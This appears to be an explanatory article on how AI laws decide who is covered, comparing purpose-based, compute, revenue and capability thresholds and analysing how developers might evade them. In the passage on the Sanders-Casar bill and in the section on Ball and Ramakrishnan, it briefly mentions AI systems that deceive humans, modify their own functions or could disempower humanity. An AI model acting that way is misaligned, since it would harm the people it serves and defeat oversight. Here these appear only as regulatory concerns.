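# Purpose-based and capability-based triggers for AI obligations

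## What a regulatory trigger is and which ones AI laws use

A regulatory trigger is the condition in a law that determines whether a duty applies to a given organization or system. For example, income tax applies once a person earns more than a set amount, and medicines law in many countries applies to a substance once somebody sells it as a treatment for disease. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) need triggers because the term covers both spam filters and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and few legislators want the same duties for both.

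Legislators can write the condition in two broad ways. A purpose-based trigger depends on what the makers of an organization or system built it to pursue, intend it to pursue, or say it pursues. A capability-based trigger depends on an attribute, which may be the size of the company, the amount of computation used to train a model, or an ability the model shows in tests. The choice affects who can evade the law and how, where evasion means any step, lawful or not, that escapes a duty while leaving the regulated conduct largely unchanged. Evading a purpose-based trigger that rests on declarations may require only rewriting a web page, while evading a capability-based trigger may require splitting a company or stopping a training run just below the compute threshold.

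Choosing a trigger is a separate decision from choosing the duties. California and New York both use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for AI developers, but a company above it has 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. A legislature could also keep California's reporting duty but apply it to any company whose stated aim is to build superhuman AI. Debates about AI laws often treat the two decisions as one. Someone who calls a law too harsh is usually objecting to its duties, and softening them would not address the objection that the law covers the wrong companies.

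### One company, several triggers

A model is a trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers called weights. A system is what people use, and it combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and any connected tools. The developer is the organization that trains the model, though a different company may sell the system. The computation used in training is a fact about the model, revenue is a fact about the developer, and intended use is mostly a fact about the system, since the same model can be part of both a homework helper and a tool for ranking job applicants.

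Laws measure training computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, in operations per second.) For a language model of the standard design, engineers estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six is a sum. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Nobody has to test a model to know C, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. That is much of its attraction for people who draft laws.

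Kestrel, an invented company, trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On 10,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations per second, training takes roughly twelve weeks. Kestrel earns $120 million a year and sells the model inside a writing assistant for offices. Its founders privately hope to build an AI that outperforms people at everything. Outside testers find that the model can break into poorly defended computer networks without human help.

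A purpose-based trigger for hiring software does not cover Kestrel, whose manuals and advertising mention only office writing. One for organizations that seek superhuman AI should cover it, but only if someone can show that the founders have this goal, and they are not required to state it in the company's charter.

A size trigger is based on a company's revenue or spending. A threshold of $500 million in revenue would be far too high to cover Kestrel. A compute threshold applies above a set number of FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 covers Kestrel but one of 10^26 does not. A tested-capability trigger applies when evaluations show that a model can do a specified thing. It covers Kestrel if the law specifies network intrusion and somebody runs the tests competently. A bank with $10 billion in revenue and a small in-house model would meet the size trigger but not the compute threshold.

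A hybrid trigger combines a purpose condition with a size, compute or capability condition. If the conditions are joined by "and", the law applies only to systems that meet both, such as hiring tools trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If they are joined by "or", it applies to all hiring tools and to any other system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, though its provisions start to apply at different dates. Many of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified mainly by their intended purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide, quotes Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. (A provider is, roughly, whoever puts a model or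 system on the market under its own name.) The evidence for that use is the provider's own instructions, sales and promotional texts, statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, a provider could not avoid high-risk classification merely by excluding a use in its terms of service.

Two routes lead into the high-risk class. Annex III lists eight areas of use:

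- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Software that its provider intends for ranking job applicants falls under the employment category, but Kestrel's writing assistant does not. If a customer turns the assistant into an applicant-ranking tool, the customer takes on a provider's duties under Article 25.

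Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status, and this exemption also depends on intended purpose. A provider can declare a system not high-risk if it is meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, spot patterns in past human decisions, or prepare an assessment. Freshfields explains that systems that profile people can never use this exemption.

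The other route, Annex I, is based on product-safety law. It covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a "safety component" of one, where that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems that serve solely for convenience, user assistance or efficiency, in ways unrelated to safety, no longer count as safety components.

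The legislators kept a second test that applies regardless of purpose: any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. Without it, a provider could seemingly avoid the rules by calling safety software efficiency software. Freshfields gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. It may still qualify because a fault could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion.

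The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for Annex III systems move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If even one unit was sold by that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. The legislators also made company size a ground for relief under the Act. They added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and of "small mid-cap" enterprises, which may file simplified technical documents and face lower ceilings on some fines.

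The Act uses a different trigger for the largest models. Article 51 covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Such a model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

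The number only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Strictly, the trigger is capability, and computation is a stand-in that is easier to measure. The amending regulation did not change Article 51 or the Commission's power to move the threshold by delegated act (a rule the Commission adopts without a new law). Article 51 has applied since August 2025, so in December 2026 the Act's compute threshold already applies to developers, while its main purpose-based trigger is still a year from taking effect.

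The AI Act therefore uses both kinds of trigger, though for different duties. A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, the new Article 5(1a), uses both in a single provision. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system intended to produce this material. A provider also may not market a system whose design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

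This is a hybrid trigger of the "or" kind, so providers gain almost nothing by relabelling a product. An image generator advertised for greeting cards still falls under the ban if ordinary users can reliably produce the forbidden images with it. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, companies may keep developing the underlying technical ability, so safeguards separate a lawful product from a banned one.

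South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses both kinds of trigger. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on use in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. It imposes separate safety duties on systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold the government sets by decree.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American states have chosen capability-based triggers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier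 developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Because the law counts integer operations, a developer can't avoid it by switching to another number format. Because it counts affiliates, moving the AI work into a small subsidiary doesn't help either. The phrase about beginning to train makes coverage depend partly on how large a run the developer plans, since a run that has just started has not yet used 10^26 operations.

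Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk and keep an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

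A developer is in the upper tier only if it exceeds both the computation and revenue thresholds. This is not a hybrid trigger, since neither threshold concerns purpose. The transparency report must list a model's intended uses, but no duty depends on what the developer writes there. SB 53 does not apply to Kestrel, which used 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If Kestrel trained a model with three times the computation, it would become a frontier developer, but its modest revenue would keep it in the lower tier.

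The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so a single violation would cost little compared with reorganizing the business to avoid the law. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold.

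New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and model transparency reports, and report critical incidents within 72 hours (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which is modelled on the Californian and New York laws (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It starts in 2027 and adds independent safety audits.

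Commentary on these statutes has mostly been about the duties they impose. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the three states and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points to an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with Michigan's H.B. 4668 as a further example. Both judgments concern what developers should have to do, so a legislator could accept them and still apply the duties to a different set of companies.

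### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The European purpose conditions concern a system and its use, and the American conditions concern computation and money. None of the provisions above depends on what a developer, as an organization, is trying to build. A bill in the US Congress comes closer, but its central definition is based on capability.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The full text was not yet available when Sanders announced the bill three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but it is now on his website. R Street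 Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), a hostile commentary by Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, links to it. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, define the target in two ways. Either kind of system would be illegal to develop or deploy:

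- a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the human mind over a wide span of work, or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level;
- a system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

These are tested-capability triggers that don't mention purpose, and the words about easy modification extend the first to abilities that a model doesn't yet show. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that AI equal to human reasoning is usually called "artificial general intelligence", while superintelligence goes beyond that. The word "match" makes the sponsors' definition broad enough to cover both.

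The definition of a system that could disempower humanity is harder to apply, because nobody can safely run a conclusive test for that ability. That may be why the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which evaluators can at least try to measure. Casar singled out these characteristics when presenting the bill. According to Roll Call, they include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

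The penalties reintroduce purpose as a trigger because they cover attempts. Sanders and Casar would punish any person or entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the corporate death penalty for companies. Covering attempts makes sense because the ban is meant to keep superintelligence from ever existing, so enforcement can't wait until there is a finished system to test.

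But in American criminal law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the offence and a substantial step towards it. Without a superintelligent system as evidence, a prosecutor would have to prove what the developer was trying to make. Kestrel's founders would probably be safe if they only hoped to build one. If they designed a superhuman system and began buying chips for it, that ambition would become evidence against them, whatever the company's website said about office writing. A court that reasoned this way would be applying a substance test, which judges purpose from conduct such as spending and design, not from declarations alone.

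## What legal and economic theory predicts about evasion

Legal theorists call a compute threshold a rule because the legislature sets the number in advance, which lets Kestrel check whether it will exceed the threshold before it trains anything. They call a substance test a standard because a court supplies its content later, by deciding what Kestrel's founders were trying to build after they have begun to build it.

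Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically cost more to create because someone must decide what the law requires before anyone acts. Standards cost more to follow and enforce because each person has to predict how a court will rule, and the court then has to decide each case. People also follow rules more closely when they can find out at low cost what the rules require. The same clarity helps a firm that wants to stay outside a law, since it knows exactly what the law covers.

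A rule saves more when more people rely on it, and few developers would rely on one for frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American developers at the frontier at five to ten. A regulator could decide ten cases individually, which would be unmanageable with millions of taxpayers. Officials can also decide how a standard applies to a particular firm before it acts. *Walking a Fine Line*, an article on how tax authorities classify transactions, lists private letter rulings and licensing among their instruments, alongside rulemaking and adjudication.

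Both purpose-based and capability-based triggers can be written as either rules or standards. A law that covers any company whose charter names superintelligence as a goal is a rule about purpose. It is as easy to apply as a compute threshold but much easier to escape. If the law instead covered any company pursuing superintelligence in substance, it would be a standard.

### Proxies and their errors

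Legislators who worry about catastrophic misuse cannot measure it directly, so they use a proxy, such as revenue or FLOP. A trigger based on a proxy is over-inclusive if it covers cases the legislature had no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should have covered. A pure revenue trigger makes both errors if it covers a bank with a small in-house model but misses Kestrel.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training computation is a bad proxy and is getting worse, though they don't object to proxies in general, which the law uses all the time. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics expected this threshold to cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, and the bill's drafters added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. But in 2024 OpenAI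 also released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Those errors arise even if nobody tries to avoid the law. Evasion adds to the under-inclusion, and economists have studied it most closely in tax.

### Lines between close substitutes

Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, began by observing that wherever officials draw a line, the things just on either side of it are close substitutes. People therefore switch to whichever side the law treats better. The main example is the American distinction between corporations, whose profits the government taxes twice, and partnerships, whose profits it taxes once.

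Until 1996 the tax authorities classified many businesses by counting four features thought typical of corporations, including centralized management and unlimited life. Lawyers learned to remove these features on paper. For example, a business did not count as having unlimited life if the death or withdrawal of a member would dissolve it, but the members could agree to keep it going, so it carried on indefinitely and still paid tax as a partnership. Weisbach calls this kind of classification "platonic" because it relies on an idea of what a corporation truly is. A statute that classified companies by whether they were truly superintelligence companies would have a similar weakness if the classification depended on features that a company could delete from its documents.

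The Treasury replaced the four factors with the "check-the-box" regulations. Roughly, a business whose shares trade publicly is taxed as a corporation, and most others can choose whether to be. Public trading is a better test because a company that wants to raise money from the public has to list its shares, so avoiding the tax means giving up that source of money.

Weisbach measures the difference with a hypothetical example in which ten similar businesses would each owe $100 in corporate tax. If the line were drawn at public trading, six would count as corporations and one of those would reorganize to escape the tax, leaving $500 in revenue. Under the four factors, all ten would count and four would reorganize, leaving $600. The four factors therefore raise $100 more than the $500 collected under the public-trading line, but they would have raised $500 more if no business had reorganized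 in response to them. Dividing 500 by 100 gives a cost ratio of five, and a government with a cheaper source of revenue should use that source instead.

A similar ratio would work for an AI law, comparing the number of developers the legislature expected to cover with the number it actually covered. If it expected to cover ten and eight of them avoided the law by rewriting their mission statements, the ratio would again be five, and the eight would have spent money on lawyers with no public benefit. Weisbach (2000), in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, pointed out that tax officials usually have to accept the categories they inherit and can only move the boundary between them. Legislators drafting a first AI law, however, can still choose what the line is based on.

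### Attributes that firms can change

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) presents a general model of regulations that target one characteristic of a product but set the requirement according to another. American fuel-economy standards, for example, target fuel consumption but are looser for larger cars. Ito and Sallee put exemptions for small firms in the same category. An AI law that requires safety work only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue also fits, with safety work as the target and revenue as the attribute.

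They write the requirement as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is the characteristic the regulator cares about, a is the attribute, κ is a fixed minimum and σ(a) is the adjustment for the attribute. If σ(a) falls as a rises, every extra unit of a loosens the requirement. A carmaker then has a reason to build bigger cars that has nothing to do with what drivers want. The strength of that incentive is the slope of σ multiplied by the cost of meeting a slightly stricter standard. Call the incentive t, and let r be the amount by which a changes for each unit of incentive. The resulting waste is roughly

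½ × r × t²

The economic loss from evasion doubles if firms respond twice as strongly to the incentive to evade, and quadruples if the incentive doubles. In Japan, Ito and Sallee found that carmakers made their cars heavier to qualify for looser fuel-economy targets.

Their model assumes that legal treatment changes gradually, while under most AI laws it changes abruptly at a threshold. Fox and Goldin (2020) note in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that with an abrupt change, two people in nearly the same situation can be treated quite differently. The incentive to evade is therefore concentrated near the threshold. A developer at 101 percent of the threshold has a strong reason to react, while one at twice the threshold has little.

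Adjusting a standard for an attribute such as weight can still be worth the waste it causes. Under a single standard for all cars, heavy cars would cost far more to bring into compliance than light ones, and a standard that varies with weight evens out the burden. A small AI developer may likewise find a full safety framework much more expensive, relative to its size, than a large one does. Carmakers can also even out their burdens by trading credits for excess compliance, which in the model removes the need to adjust for an attribute. Safety testing is harder to trade, since one developer's careful tests do nothing to make another developer's model safer.

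The model also assumes that the attribute itself is harmless, so any change in it is pure waste. AI triggers differ most from one another on this point. If a developer trains a smaller model to avoid a compute threshold, the public gets a somewhat weaker and probably less dangerous model, which is part of what the legislature wanted. (Ito and Sallee mention that a link between attribute and harm could justify such regulation, though they do not model it.) Rewriting a mission statement to avoid a purpose-based trigger wastes almost nothing, so the formula gives a tiny loss, but the public loses all the protection of the duty and the AI model is as dangerous as before.

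### When evasion pays

These theories reduce to a simple condition for a firm that cares only about money. It evades a duty when

C > M + p × F

C is the cost of complying. M is the cost of changing the attribute that triggers the duty, including any lost business. Let p be the probability that a regulator detects and proves the evasion, and F the amount the firm then pays in fines, legal fees and late compliance.

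Suppose Kestrel has grown and now spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. It plans a training run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, three times its last one. Four countries impose the same safety duties, each with a different trigger. Complying costs $20 million a year in each country, and a company caught evading loses $60 million. These figures and those in the table are invented, and the table is in millions of dollars.

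| Move | Trigger | M | p × F | Gain from evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the mission | Declared aim of building superhuman AI | 0.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Splitting spending among affiliates | More than $1 billion a year spent by one company | 6 | 10% × 60 = 6 | 8 |
| Training just below the line | More than 10^26 FLOP | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Leaving a capability untested | Tests that show network intrusion | −1 | 0 | 21 |

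To reword its declaration, Kestrel has to pay a lawyer and put up a new web page. This is legal, and the company expects no penalty, because the law in that country depends only on what companies declare. Splitting into two companies would require separate boards, accounts and contracts, and a court might still treat the two as one.

To stay below the compute threshold, Kestrel must cut its run by about 7 percent and sell a slightly weaker model, which is only just worth doing. If it had planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have to cut two thirds of it, which might cost $200 million in sales, so it would comply instead. The condition therefore predicts that some developers will bunch just under a compute threshold, but that those far above it will not cut their runs to get below it.

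Leaving the capability untested is the developer's best move of the four, because it saves the cost of the tests. A legislature could require the tests, but it would then need another trigger to determine which developers must run them.

If the first country adds a substance test to its law, rewriting the web page is no longer enough. If the chance of detection and proof rises from zero to 40 percent, the expected penalty is $24 million. Rewording then costs $24.5 million in total, more than the $20 million cost of complying. At a 20 percent chance, rewording costs only $12.5 million in total, so Kestrel still rewords. The two options cost the same at 32.5 percent (19.5 ÷ 60).

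The size of the penalty matters as much as the odds of being caught. If F were only $1 million, California's maximum for a single violation, rewording would cost just $1.5 million even if the company were certain to be caught. The founders can also lower p, for instance by no longer writing about their ambitions in emails. A company that never had the forbidden aim may have budgets much like Kestrel's, so a substance test also burdens innocent firms, which have to prove they lacked that aim.

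### Compute as a first filter

Which trigger is hardest to escape therefore depends on M and p, and the main camps in the debate disagree about both. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for using training computation as the trigger when the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was new. Computation correlates with what a model can do, and so with its risks. Developers can calculate it in advance, and the companies that rent out chips can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. It also tracks cost, so a threshold spares developers with little money.

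Heim and Koessler's argument about evasion closely fits the condition above. For a given design and training method, a developer that uses less computation gets a less capable model, so avoiding the obligations this way means giving up capability the developer wants. More efficient algorithms do let developers reach the same capability with less computation, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress in the field, not circumvention.

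One proposal uses a computation threshold only as an initial filter. A developer above it would have to notify the government and test its model, and the results would help determine what precautions it must take. Capability tests track risk better than computation does, but they cannot serve as the filter because a regulator needs a measure that is easy to take early in a model's life. The filter also weakens the incentive to leave a capability untested, since a developer above the threshold would have to run the tests regardless of what it hopes to find.

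Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run. Later refinement usually used about 1 percent as much computation, though they acknowledged it could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put refinement at 10 to 20 percent of the total. Developers had also found that a model performs better if it computes for longer while answering, and that computation does not count as training. A developer that can recover lost ability this way loses little by training below the threshold. In Kestrel's case, M might fall from $15 million to $3 million.

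A legislature can count more kinds of computation toward a threshold. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Every extension raises questions of definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a small model counts if a larger, regulated model discovered its design. They worry that such questions have many plausible answers, that different states will choose different ones, and that developers will pick whichever keeps them under the threshold. Regulators, they fear, would then audit training methods with no gain in safety.

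### Regulating uses

Others would regulate what people do with AI, as the EU AI Act does for hiring and credit. Supporters say this leaves developers free to experiment without licences or technical standards. A model's danger also depends heavily on its setting. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose relying on this approach at the frontier, but they grant that it covers some risks a model-based trigger can miss, such as a developer using its own systems to trade in financial markets.

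Use-based triggers also have an advantage against evasion, because a purpose that buyers must know about is much harder to disguise than one that only the founders need to know. Kestrel can keep its founders' hopes private, but a company that sells applicant-ranking software has to tell employers what the software does. It would lose customers if it relabelled the software, so M is high. The advantage shrinks with general assistants, because a customer can use one to rank applicants without the seller mentioning that use. The regulator then has to watch thousands of customers, so p falls.

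Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to purpose-based triggers. First, the dangers that most concern them, such as a model that deceives its users, take shape during training, and users can hardly be expected to detect them. Second, legislators would have to foresee what people will do with general-purpose systems, and may draft very broadly to be safe. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Only businesses that met the federal definition of small were exempt. Such over-inclusive rules give many harmless firms a reason to look for ways to avoid them.

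### Regulating large developers

Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would apply duties to the developer as a whole once it spends enough on AI. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank. It can let a spy steal its methods, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or combine dozens of small models into one powerful system, and a threshold for a single model would not cover any of these cases.

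Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered basing the trigger on dangerous capabilities. Their main objection is that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so it would be unwise to make a law's coverage depend on the answers. They also object that such a trigger would encourage developers "to avoid investigating, analyzing, and disclosing the potentially dangerous properties" of their models, because a finding of danger would bring them under the law. This is why Kestrel gained most by leaving a capability untested. Avoiding tests is worse than ordinary evasion, such as splitting a company in two, because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about those properties and would learn less if they stopped testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous behaviour, but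 they would draft it with caution.

A developer could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting into companies that each spend less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with this kind of evasion. Veil-piercing lets a court disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy judges can merge the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat several firms as a single employer, and banking regulators look at which companies control others. Few companies could claim to be at the frontier, so a sham division would be easy to spot.

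The reply is convincing when the split is a sham. If a common-control test raises Kestrel's chance of being caught from 10 to 50 percent, splitting costs $36 million in total and no longer pays. But the doctrines differ in strength. Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, and they do so only after the fact, so a statute would work better if it added up affiliates' spending from the start. Even then, two developers with different owners could share research by contract, and no ownership test would treat them as one.

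Ball and Ramakrishnan take under-inclusion more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a law that covers only developers who spend heavily will miss most of the risk. They believe the largest developers would still need special rules then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

### A clause that combines aim and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a sample clause, with wording they call illustrative, to show that their trigger could work in a statute. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present it as a spending trigger, but it is a hybrid of the "and" kind because it requires both the spending and the purpose. The research must be activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models on broad data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving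 them abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

Without such a limit, the clause would cover a company that spent $1 billion on software for sorting parcels. Because the aim concerns a future model, the clause can apply before there is a finished model to test. The words "plans to spend" similarly extend it to a newly funded developer that hasn't yet spent the money.

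The word "express" refers to what a developer declares, so if it stood alone, a developer could avoid the trigger by deleting a sentence from its website. The word "foreseeable" prevents this. It fits results better than aims, but a court would probably ask what an informed outsider would expect the research to produce. This would make the test one of substance, and it would cover Kestrel if the company's methods and budget pointed towards human-level ability, even if every document it published was about office writing.

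An "and" trigger still lets an evader escape by changing whichever condition is easier to change. Kestrel spends $1.2 billion, so it only has to reclassify $200 million as research on something narrow, such as speech recognition for call centres, rather than disown its whole mission. It could also divide the spending among affiliates, because the clause applies to "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention them. Or it could avoid coverage indefinitely by spending $990 million every year.

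Nearly the same words appear in a proposed federal statute, Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It is a private draft with Ball named as its author, and it has no sponsor or bill number on its opening page. It would require covered developers to publish a safety and security framework, with the Federal Trade Commission as enforcer. The definition of frontier research keeps the "express or foreseeable aim", but Ball changed how the money is counted:

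| | Sample clause | Draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than $1 billion | $1 billion or more |
| Period | One calendar year, past or planned | Any rolling 36 months |
| Affiliates | Not mentioned | Pooled if under common control |
| Planned spending | Counts | Does not count |

A developer that spends an average of $333 million a year would meet the new threshold, and one that spends $990 million a year would cross it in the thirteenth month. Control means 25 percent of the votes, the power to appoint most of the board, or any other controlling influence. An investor could stop at 24 percent to avoid the voting test, but the last test is a standard, so a regulator could still find that the investor has control.

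Developers could still avoid coverage by reclassifying their spending. The draft counts expenditure "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so a developer has a reason to bundle that research into larger projects that are mostly about something else. An auditor would have to decide what each project was for. The deadline for a newly covered developer runs from the date its audited accounts first show the threshold amount, so accountants would be the first to apply the purpose condition.

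In the same draft, Ball uses an "or" trigger for another duty, publishing a specification of how a model should behave. The duty applies to any developer of a language model "designed primarily for children", and to any developer with at least 25 million monthly users whose products minors may foreseeably use. If nobody checked the model's design, a small company could escape the duty by rebranding its children's chatbot as a family one, but a company with 25 million monthly users would still be covered.

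## Legal analyses of the loopholes in AI statutes

Kestrel's four ways of escaping its duties are hypothetical, but lawyers and computer scientists have searched AI statutes for real loopholes, meaning wording that would let a firm avoid its duties without giving up its business. Most of this work concerns the EU AI Act, which has many disputable definitions.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the Act for opportunities for avoision, which is conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its aim. They listed a move only if it complied with the Act's wording, ran against the Act's intent in some way, and was economically rational, for instance by costing less than compliance.

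Because a firm can lawfully avoid a duty by changing whatever triggers it, the expected penalty is close to zero, and the firm only has to compare the cost of that change with the cost of complying. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. At those prices, a firm might rewrite its manuals to escape the EU AI Act, but it would be unlikely to split into two companies. The heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, give it another reason to stay within the Act's wording.

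Reading a statute this way can identify how firms might avoid it, but not how often they do. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms avoiding the Act, which was still new, so they relied on precedents from other fields, several of them American. No court had interpreted the Act, and they acknowledged that some of the strategies they identified might prove implausible once courts did.

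### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort the moves into three tiers by how much of the Act a firm escapes. In the scope tier, the firm argues that the Act doesn't apply to it at all. In the exemptions tier, it accepts that the Act covers its kind of AI but claims an exception, such as the one for research. In the categories tier, it remains regulated but argues that its AI belongs in a class with lighter duties.

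A firm could try to avoid the Act by having a person make the final decision. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and operating with some autonomy, so the firm could argue that its software falls outside the definition because it only advises a human. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer and object that the danger remains because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. The firm's argument also looks weak because the Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, since it does not change the system's purpose.

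A firm could also wrap an AI component in fixed-rule software and present the whole as ordinary software. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that the boundary between AI and ordinary software is unclear for data analytics and statistical tools. But any system that uses a large language model is almost certainly covered, so this would not help Kestrel.

The remaining loopholes depend on geography. The Act covers foreign providers if people use their system's output in the EU. A firm could therefore try to avoid coverage by having staff abroad read the output and send only their own decision to Europe. The drafters foresaw something like this, and the preamble extends the Act to output that a foreign provider intends for use in the EU. Slaughter and May worry that the Act could instead reach too far, because one AI-generated post made in India and shared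 on European social media could bring the AI system's original provider under it.

### Three ways to redescribe a purpose

The purpose-based moves fall in the lower two tiers. The simplest is to define a system's intended purpose narrowly, because a provider that lists few uses has fewer to test and document. Article 25 can also pass a provider's duties to a customer who finds a new high-risk use for the system, so Yew and colleagues see an incentive for providers to avoid anticipating how people will use their products.

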